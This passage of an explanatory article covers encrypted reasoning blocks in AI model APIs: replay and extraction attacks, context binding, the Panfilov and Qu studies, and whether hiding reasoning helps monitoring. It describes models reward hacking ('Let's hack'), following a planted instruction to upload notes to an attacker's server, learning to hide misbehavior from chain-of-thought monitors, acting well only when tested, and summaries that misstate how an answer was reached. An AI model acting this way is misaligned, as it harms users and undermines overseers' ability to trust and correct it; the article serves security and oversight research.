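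Claude generated the reasoning block in turn 35 after 34 full turns. The software now sends that block after a summary and only four full turns, so it fails the check. The other nine blocks fail for the same reason. The company has no interest in extracting the reasoning, but the API can't distinguish the company's edit from an attacker's.

An October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking* lists this kind of shortening among the causes of the error. It also lists reminders that the software inserts for one turn and later removes, and system prompts that the software rebuilds between requests. If a rebuilt prompt includes the current time, that alone could trigger the error.

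Sending the same request again won't help, but the developer can do one of three things:

- **Drop the blocks.** The API can remove the failing blocks and continue. Claude then has the visible text of the last ten turns but not the reasoning behind it, and may have to work some of it out again. Anthropic warns that this can greatly increase the number of output tokens, and recommends it only as a stopgap.
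- **Let Anthropic shorten the conversation.** Shortening on Anthropic's servers never triggers the error. It can also keep the latest turns word for word and prepare the summary while the agent keeps working. This feature was still in beta when Anthropic announced the change.
- **Stop editing.** The software can leave the history alone and put new instructions in new messages at the end. Unedited conversations let the API reuse more of its cached work, which makes them cheaper and faster per token, but the company is back to sending all 180,000.

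The second option is probably best for most developers, though it moves a job they used to control to the provider's servers. Software that works with several companies' models may also need special handling for Claude. OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models, gives customers moving to Fable 5.1 a checklist that includes replacing temporary reminders and returning reasoning blocks unchanged.

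Panfilov and colleagues had proposed a looser check that would cause fewer of these problems. Each block would carry a fingerprint calculated as

fingerprint = H(user, session, H(previous reasoning, salt₂), salt₁)

Here H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that changes if the text changes. The salts are extra values mixed into the calculation. A block would depend on its user, its session and the reasoning just before it, but not on the whole transcript.

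Removing old turns would still break such a chain, because the first surviving block would have lost its predecessor. The researchers therefore suggest that the provider store one overall fingerprint for each session, calculated from the fingerprints of all its blocks using a Merkle tree. In a session of 1,024 blocks, the provider could then confirm that a surviving block belongs there using log₂(1,024) = 10 other fingerprints, without the other blocks. It would have to store a little data for every session, but much less than the reasoning itself.

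They also suggest that providers never accept the same block twice. Taken literally, this would break ordinary use, because a customer's software resends earlier blocks with each new request.

### Checking the account and the model

A complete log contains the right messages in the right order, so a check on the conversation alone would do little to protect someone who had published one. Anthropic has a separate rule about accounts.

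Reasoning blocks from Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 work only in the account that created them or in a linked account. Anthropic automatically links accounts that belong to the same parent organization. The API drops blocks from any other account without returning an error, and Claude answers without that reasoning. Anthropic says this helps protect leaked transcripts and makes it harder for distillers to continue from a new account after a ban.

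This rule burdens users less than the check on the conversation does. Someone who switches accounts mid-session gets a slower and more expensive next response. The rule affects researchers more if they publish an agent's session for others to continue, because they can no longer pass on the reasoning.

The rule only distinguishes between accounts. A company that builds a chat application may use one account for all its users, so it must itself keep each user's blocks separate.

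Anthropic also limits which models can read a block. On its own API, the rules for its recent models in late 2026 were:

| Model that wrote the reasoning | Other recent models that can read it |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2 | Only each other |

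Reasoning can move to a more capable model but not to a less capable one. This blocks replay through a weaker model.

When a customer starts a task on Fable 5.2 and switches to Opus 5.5 to save money, Opus cannot use the earlier reasoning. According to Anthropic, Fable can read it again when the customer switches back, if the software has kept the reasoning blocks. Similarly, when a model refuses a request and a substitute takes over, the substitute has to answer without the first model's reasoning.

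### What OpenAI and Google have published

According to OpenAI's developer guide in late November, the API discards earlier reasoning when a conversation moves to a different organization or user. OpenAI probably began enforcing this rule after early July, when Panfilov and colleagues could still move reasoning blocks between users. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) has no entry between June and November 5 about encrypted reasoning or tying it to a context, and it doesn't show when enforcement began or whether OpenAI now also compares the rest of the conversation.

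Google calls its encrypted blocks thought signatures. Google's *Thought signatures* tells developers to return each signature in the exact part of the conversation where they received it, and describes strict validation when the model calls a tool. Google says in its cloud documentation that it made this validation stricter with Gemini 3 to improve performance. Requiring a signature to be present helps the model keep track of its task, but doesn't by itself show that the signature came from the current conversation.

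The evidence that Google repaired the replay flaw comes from outside researchers, who described the repairs only in general terms. Because developers don't know the rules of the check, they can't plan around it. They also can't tell whether old logs are still readable, so they have to assume they are.

### Keeping the reasoning on the server, or deleting it

When a provider stores the reasoning on its own server, the customer gets a reference number instead of a block. This prevents replay only if the server also checks who is using the number. A number that worked from any account would be as easy to reuse as an unbound block.

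OpenAI has been moving in this direction for convenience. It added server-side shortening of conversations in February 2026. In September it released a public beta of its Agents API, which runs lasting sessions for customers and handles shortening and recovery.

Storing reasoning on the provider's servers makes customers more dependent on the provider. In a June 2025 post on OpenAI's forum, *Unable to fetch encrypted content with stored responses*, a developer complained that OpenAI would not supply an encrypted copy of the reasoning for responses it had stored, so the developer could no longer switch projects partway through a conversation or resume one after 30 days.

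The objection that server storage conflicts with zero data retention is weaker for some of the strongest models. As of October 2026, Anthropic offered Fable 5.1 and three related models with zero data retention only to customers it had expressly authorized.

A simpler protection is for the provider to delete the reasoning after every answer and send the customer no copy, which leaves nothing to replay or leak. Panfilov and colleagues note that several providers support this, and that Alibaba's recent Qwen models offer it as an option. But deletion at the end of a turn doesn't protect the reasoning while the model is still calling tools. Qu and colleagues consider deleting it sooner impractical because a model needs its reasoning to finish the task.

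Providers have been keeping reasoning for longer. Anthropic says its older models drop the reasoning from earlier turns, while its newer ones keep all of it by default. OpenAI added what it calls persisted reasoning with GPT-5.6 in July 2026. Anthropic argues mainly that keeping the reasoning saves tokens on long tasks because the work is cached, but the reasoning also takes up space in the context, and customers pay for it as input. Keeping it also leaves more hidden text that a later request in the same conversation could expose.

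### Revoking old blocks

A provider can't tie a block to an account or conversation after issuing it. To protect logs that strangers have already copied, Panfilov and colleagues recommend retiring the keys that sealed the old blocks and refusing to open anything sealed with them. This would make every copy of those blocks permanently unreadable.

It would also break the paused work of honest customers, some of whom keep large archives of sessions. The researchers therefore suggest that the provider accept both old and new blocks for a fixed period, and run a service that reissues blocks to customers who can prove that a session was theirs. Leaked logs would remain readable until the period ends, so a provider has to weigh the privacy of the logs' owners against the convenience of other customers.

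A provider can also revoke blocks selectively. Anthropic's API may leave out a block that another account produced if that account is no longer in good standing. This helps against a distiller whose account Anthropic has closed, but it doesn't protect an honest customer who accidentally published a log, because that customer's account is still in good standing.

### Refusing requests and detecting extraction

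All these checks control whether the reasoning reaches a model, but the model that continues a conversation still has to read it. Context binding can't detect someone who leaves the conversation unchanged and persuades the model to repeat its reasoning in the next message.

Providers therefore also train models to refuse such requests. This works only if every model that can read a block has been trained this way, since an attacker will choose the model that complies most readily. Limiting which models can read a block reduces the number the provider has to train.

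Refusals can inconvenience people who want to know how a model reached its answer, and Anthropic advises developers to read the reasoning summary instead. Several recent Claude models can also write short progress updates between tool calls for people watching an agent work. The updates cover what the model has found and what it will do next, and the developer receives a summary of each one, usually a sentence or two. They are useful as status messages but reveal little of the reasoning.

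A provider can also look for suspicious patterns across many requests. Panfilov and colleagues suggest flagging accounts that submit the same block in many different sessions or cause unusually many decryption errors. They also suggest comparing the models' reasoning with text found in public or in abuse reports, to detect leaks the provider failed to prevent. Anthropic says it uses improved classifiers to detect distillation, but its announcement gives no figures for how many campaigns they catch or how often they flag honest customers.

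Detection works better against bulk extraction than against a single theft, because collecting millions of traces leaves a pattern, while stealing one may take only a few requests. Errors are also an ambiguous signal. The programming company in the example above would cause many of them without doing anything wrong if its software kept shortening conversations.

### Withholding counts and summaries

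Attackers use token counts and summaries to check extracted traces, so a provider might withhold both to stop them. Qu and colleagues tested several defenses on three open models, with 100 questions for each. The table gives the percentage of traces that their attack still extracted nearly word for word. Rows marked "adapted" show the results after the researchers adjusted the attack to the defense.

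| Defense | DeepSeek | Qwen | GLM | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 24 | 48 | 46.0 |
| Reasoning-token count removed | 25 | 2 | 17 | 14.7 |
| Reasoning-token count removed, attack adapted | 49 | 5 | 37 | 30.3 |
| All token counts removed, last attempt kept | 29 | 0 | 16 | 15.0 |
| All token counts removed, longest attempt kept | 23 | 0 | 13 | 12.0 |
| Reported count wrong by up to 10% | 31 | 1 | 19 | 17.0 |
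| Reported count wrong by 20–30% | 27 | 0 | 12 | 13.0 |
| Protective system prompt, attack adapted | 29 | 0 | 0 | 9.7 |
| Reasoning deleted after the first tool call | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |

Removing only the reasoning-token count did little to stop the attack once the researchers adapted it, because the bill still showed the total number of tokens and the attacker could subtract the tokens in the visible text.

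Removing all the token counts worked better, but the attack still succeeded 12% to 15% of the time in the two rows where the attacker kept the last or the longest attempt, without using a count or a summary. The hidden text was still in the model's context, and the counts and summaries had only helped the attacker choose the best copy.

The results behind those averages varied widely by model. The attack never succeeded on Qwen in these two tests, but it recovered about a quarter of DeepSeek's traces. The researchers didn't adapt the attack to the missing counts, so 12% to 15% isn't an upper limit. But commercial models with special training might resist the attack better than these open ones.

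False counts also have a practical problem. The researchers assumed that the attacker wouldn't know the numbers were wrong. If a provider told customers that the counts could be 30% too high or too low, customers would reasonably object to being billed by them. Charging for the true number instead would reveal it, as with rounding.

The protective system prompt was the best practical defense on average, and it costs almost nothing. On DeepSeek, though, it did no better than removing all the counts, so it isn't enough for a provider whose model behaves similarly.

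### What users can do

Panfilov and colleagues recommend removing every encrypted reasoning block from an agent's log before publishing it whenever the agent has seen private information. They also advise companies not to keep raw API transcripts in shared workspaces, even after cleaning the readable text.

Anthropic gives more precise advice to developers who want to keep part of the reasoning. When they remove a secret from a conversation, they should also remove every reasoning block after the first place it appears. If a password first appeared in turn 4, the model couldn't have learned it from the conversation while reasoning in turns 1 to 3, but any later block might repeat it. If the password was in the system prompt, they should remove all the blocks. On models that check the conversation, the developer loses no additional reasoning by following this advice, because deleting the password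 from turn 4 already invalidates the later blocks.

Removing the blocks with ordinary software is safer than asking the agent to clean up its own session, since agents given that task have listed the secrets again in their hidden reasoning. People who download someone else's log should remove its blocks before continuing the session, because a block can contain planted instructions that they cannot read. Owners who want to resume their work later can keep an unedited copy of the log in private storage.

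## The arguments for hiding reasoning and for showing it

Providers could avoid most of the drawbacks of protecting hidden reasoning by showing it. At the end of their paper about the replay flaw, Panfilov and colleagues ask whether providers should encrypt reasoning at all, and they find evidence on both sides.

### Copying, harmful text and clutter

The commercial reason for hiding reasoning is that it makes a model harder to copy. Student models can still learn from answers and summaries, but the richest training material becomes harder to obtain. In 2024, OpenAI cited "competitive advantage" as a reason for hiding reasoning. The developer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, interpreted this to mean that the company didn't want rivals to train on reasoning it had invested in.

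Hiding reasoning also keeps harmful text from users. A model may work out hazardous details before it refuses a request, and filters are less reliable on reasoning traces than on answers. Panfilov and colleagues criticize much about encrypted reasoning, but it seems beneficial to them that a model can consider harmful information without divulging it. A model can hardly judge whether a chemistry question is dangerous without thinking about what the answer would let someone do.

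Raw traces are also unpleasant to read. In *What Is Reasoning*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) regrets that providers hide them, but he notes that the traces of open-weight models can be long and confusing, which is probably a good reason to keep them apart from what users normally see. It is a weak reason to withhold them altogether, though, because an application could put them behind a button.

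### The monitoring argument

OpenAI's other reason in 2024 was that hiding reasoning would help it monitor its models. This is the main safety argument for hiding reasoning, and it is based on how companies train these models.

Reinforcement learning usually rewards a reasoning model for its final answer, not its reasoning, so the model has no direct incentive to make its reasoning trace look good. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that the trace may therefore reveal things that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to misbehave. Models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their training, and a model following a prompt injection might write that it was transferring money "because the website instructed me to".

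Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also give a reason based on how the models work. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed series of layers. Information can get from a late layer back to an early one only if the model writes a token and then reads it. A long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to go through the written text. On easy tasks a model may write out its reasoning only because it tends to, and that tendency could disappear, but on hard tasks it needs the text as working memory. Korbak and colleagues think many of the most severe harms would require this kind of reasoning, though they call this an open question.

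Grading a model's reasoning trace during training may teach the model to hide signs of misbehavior. OpenAI therefore chose not to train o1's traces to follow its policies or please users, and it hid them because it didn't want users to see traces without that training.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes the same connection in its *Issue Brief* (2026). It advises developers, all else being equal, not to train reasoning to "look nice". It declines to recommend publishing the reasoning because publication could create outside pressure to "sanitize" it.

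### Does monitoring require hiding?

Strictly speaking, monitoring only requires the provider not to train on the traces. A company could meet that requirement and still show users every trace.

Some companies have shown their models' reasoning traces, and this did not obviously make the models impossible to monitor. In 2025, OpenAI compared its own models with others, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small DeepSeek model, which all give access to their full reasoning. It found most frontier reasoning models "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so". This is weak evidence, because any harm from showing traces would probably build up over several generations of models.

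The better argument for hiding reasoning is that it makes developers less tempted to train models to produce presentable traces. Suppose a model with visible reasoning calls a customer an idiot in its trace and then answers politely. Screenshots spread, and the developer's quickest fix is to penalize such remarks in training. The next model writes nicer traces, but nobody can be sure what else it has learned to leave out. Korbak and colleagues warn that visibility could create strong pressure to make reasoning "look safe" and to avoid ordinary legal and reputational trouble. However, they also say that visible reasoning would let users notice and report problems, and they make no recommendation either way. Their paper supports hiding traces much less strongly than it supports not training on them.

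Visible traces can also affect training by accident. A trace may influence people who see it while rating an answer. If a company uses their ratings to train a reward model, which then grades other answers automatically, the raters' preferences about reasoning carry over to the reward model even if it never sees a trace. The company could prevent this by collecting ratings only from people who saw the answer alone.

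Many other pressures on reasoning are unrelated to users. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* describes several, and *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds another, the accidental grading of reasoning traces.

| What could make traces less revealing | Does hiding them from users help? |
|---|---|
| The company trains traces to avoid embarrassment or lawsuits | Yes, by reducing the pressure |
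| People who rate answers also see the traces | Only if the raters are ordinary users |
| Traces get into the grading by accident | No |
| Training on answers also changes the reasoning, because one model writes both | No |
| Developers repeatedly use traces to find and fix flaws in training, which may favor models that reveal less | No |
| New kinds of model reason without writing text | No |

OpenAI published an investigation of accidental grading in May 2026, more than a year and a half after it began hiding traces from users. In November, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can make a model better at controlling what it writes in its trace. They expect that monitoring models through their reasoning will become harder as models grow more intelligent. The UK AI Security Institute came to a similar view in *How AI systems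 are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), reporting that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

Hiding reasoning therefore makes it easier for a company to keep a promise not to train on it, but the promise is still needed. Hiding also makes the promise harder to check. If a company that shows its traces began training its models to produce cleaner ones, users might notice the reasoning becoming more polite from one model to the next. Outsiders can't make that comparison when the traces are hidden, so they have to trust the company.

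### What users lose

The evidence that reasoning traces are good for monitoring is also an argument for letting users see them. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute report that draws on interviews with 25 experts, calls reasoning the most informative signal currently available. It describes monitoring actions alone as a minimum that is not sufficient, and customers who cannot see the reasoning can monitor only actions.

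The provider can still read the trace, but it often doesn't know what the customer wanted. Suppose an agent tidying a company's files decides in its reasoning that one contract is an outdated copy of another, and deletes the supposed copy. The provider's monitor sees a sensible explanation and a routine deletion, but anyone at the company would have known that both contracts were in force.

Panfilov and colleagues argue that, commercial concerns aside, showing users the unredacted reasoning appears better for safety. Many users could then watch for problems that a small group of safety researchers might miss. A few curious users can find a pattern even if most people never read thousands of words of rough notes, and companies could run their own monitoring software on the traces.

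Hiding reasoning also prevents users from seeing how their data is used. A travel agent built on a language model might find a hospital appointment in someone's email, rule out certain flights because of it, and list only the remaining ones. If the reasoning is hidden, the user can't tell that the agent used medical information, or that the encrypted block in the session log may now contain it. Panfilov and colleagues think people need to know what a model has stored and how that information affected its actions before they can make informed decisions about sharing data.

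Hiding reasoning also makes planted instructions harder to notice. Besides their short demonstration with a presentation file, Panfilov and colleagues hid an instruction in an encrypted block near the end of a log from a long research task. When a model continued the task, it followed the instruction, keeping notes on its methods and uploading them to the attacker's server after every change. If the reasoning had been readable, the person resuming the task could at least have searched it for unfamiliar web addresses. Context binding can stop a block like this from working in someone else's session, so the example is a better argument against the old design than against hiding reasoning in general. But a prompt injection can also arrive through an ordinary web page, and the model's reasoning may be the first place anyone could see that it had worked.

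Businesses sometimes need to explain why their software did something. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes searching his session logs for an agent's reasoning and finding a 600-character signature with no readable text. He warns developers to consider this before they promise an audit trail. They can record the inputs, outputs and actions, but not the reasoning that led to the actions.

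Raw reasoning wouldn't be a complete audit trail either. Korbak and colleagues stress that a model can do some harmful reasoning internally while its trace looks harmless. An auditor who treated the trace as complete could be falsely reassured. The trace would still be better evidence than a summary, which can leave out some of what the trace contains.

### Can users trust the summaries?

Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas of Claude's thinking. For one mathematics problem, Panfilov and colleagues could compare such a summary with the reasoning they had decoded.

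In the problem, from the 2025 AIME, contestants must find the smallest possible total distance from a point to the five corners of a given pentagon. That distance has the form m + n√p, and they must give m + n + p as their answer. The distance is 38 + 19√3, so the answer is 38 + 19 + 3 = 60.

According to the summary, Claude Opus 4.8 used the law of cosines to find two lengths, noticed that two of the triangles were right-angled, and then set up coordinates. In the decoded trace, however, the model begins by calling this a known AIME problem and giving the answer as 60. It then starts on the geometry but repeatedly stops to try to remember the solution, at one point attributing the problem to the 2019 contest.

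A teacher or researcher who read only the summary would conclude that the model had worked out the answer, when it may have remembered it. They would then be too confident when relying on the model for a new problem with no published answer.

Panfilov and colleagues say they came across a considerable number of unfaithful summaries, but they found them incidentally while reading traces, so these examples show that the problem exists but not how common it is. They also report that 9 of 18 Opus traces gave the answer before deriving it. Even if those 18 were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 74%. The 9-of-18 figure also doesn't show how many of the summaries left out the early answer.

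There seems to be no published measurement of how often providers' summaries mislead. A useful study would need at least two scores:

support = claims in the summary that the trace backs up ÷ all claims in the summary

completeness = important points in the trace that the summary mentions ÷ all important points in the trace

The pentagon summary might score perfectly on support, since its calculations are correct and the model may have made all of them, but it would score lower on completeness because it omits the remembered answer.

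The closest existing evidence covers only whether models' reasoning supports the claims in providers' summaries of it. Qu and colleagues found that the reasoning they extracted supported most of these claims, but for most of the models they had used the same summaries to guide the extraction.

Research on the traces themselves is further along. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes an inexpensive method in which a language model scores raw traces for legibility and coverage. Researchers could adapt the method to summaries, but the legibility score would be misleading because summarizers are meant to make reasoning easy to read. Panfilov and colleagues worry that tidy summaries conceal how hard some GPT traces are to follow.

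A provider could fairly easily estimate what share of its summaries are misleading, since it has both the full reasoning and the summary for a huge number of requests. A random sample of about 400 pairs would be enough to estimate that share to within five percentage points, provided the people judging them agreed on what counts as misleading.

Until then, users have good reason to be cautious about summaries. Anthropic's reasoning model never receives the summary, so the company can make summaries as polite and harmless as it likes without putting pressure on the reasoning itself. This helps monitoring, because the company can clean up the summary and leave the trace alone. But it also makes a reassuring summary poor evidence that the reasoning was harmless.

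### Partial access

One option is for providers to show their models' reasoning only to outside researchers who agree to keep it confidential. An abstract in Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* argues that external evaluators need deeper access than they have now, including to a model's internal workings. Without this access, Apollo warns, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify companies' safety claims. A model that recognizes a test may behave well only during the test, and it may or may not mention its suspicion in its reasoning.

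Access of this kind fits the monitoring argument well, because confidential readers don't create public embarrassment and so add little pressure to clean up the traces. They could check whether a company had kept its promise not to train on the traces, and measure how faithfully summaries reflect the reasoning. But they would see only a sample of the reasoning, and would know no more than the provider does about what each customer wanted.

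Another option is to give full traces to business customers under contract, as Anthropic offered to do in 2025. McCanna understood Anthropic's documentation to require an enterprise agreement. A bank or hospital might well accept strict terms in exchange for a proper record of an agent's reasoning. But it can be difficult for a provider to know who its customer is. Anthropic has alleged that MiniMax used a shell company to set up a reseller of American models. Every customer with readable traces would also have to protect them from theft. People with ordinary accounts, who are least able to negotiate, would not get full traces.

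Panfilov and colleagues suggest that providers consider eventually ending encryption of reasoning traces from models that are no longer at the frontier. Competitors would gain less from these traces, while the public could study how commercial models reason. Providers would have to apply the change only to new requests, because unlocking old reasoning blocks would expose the passwords and personal details in logs that people have already published. Older models can also write hazardous text, so some filtering would still be necessary.

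Publishing a model's reasoning after a two-year delay would still give the company some reason to make that reasoning presentable, because it would know that the public will eventually read it. The pressure is probably weaker than with immediate publication, because an embarrassing remark from a retired model is less newsworthy. The published reasoning would also be of limited use for overseeing the models deployed by then, especially if they do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

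Providers could also tell users more without showing any reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues want them, at a minimum, to disclose when personal information has entered the hidden reasoning and to explain exactly how they protect it. A notice that a session's reasoning contains the user's home address would give a competitor nothing to train on, but would warn the user not to publish the log. Such notices would depend on software that can find private details in traces, and the detectors tested so far miss some of those details.

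Korbak and colleagues and the Frontier Model Forum both recommend publishing test results that show how well monitors can follow each model's reasoning. Korbak and colleagues add that if a model becomes harder to monitor during training, its developer might go back to an earlier version. Published results would let outsiders see whether monitoring was getting worse, which matters most if companies justify hiding reasoning by saying that this helps monitoring. But companies would be testing their own models unless outside evaluators could run the same tests on the original reasoning traces.
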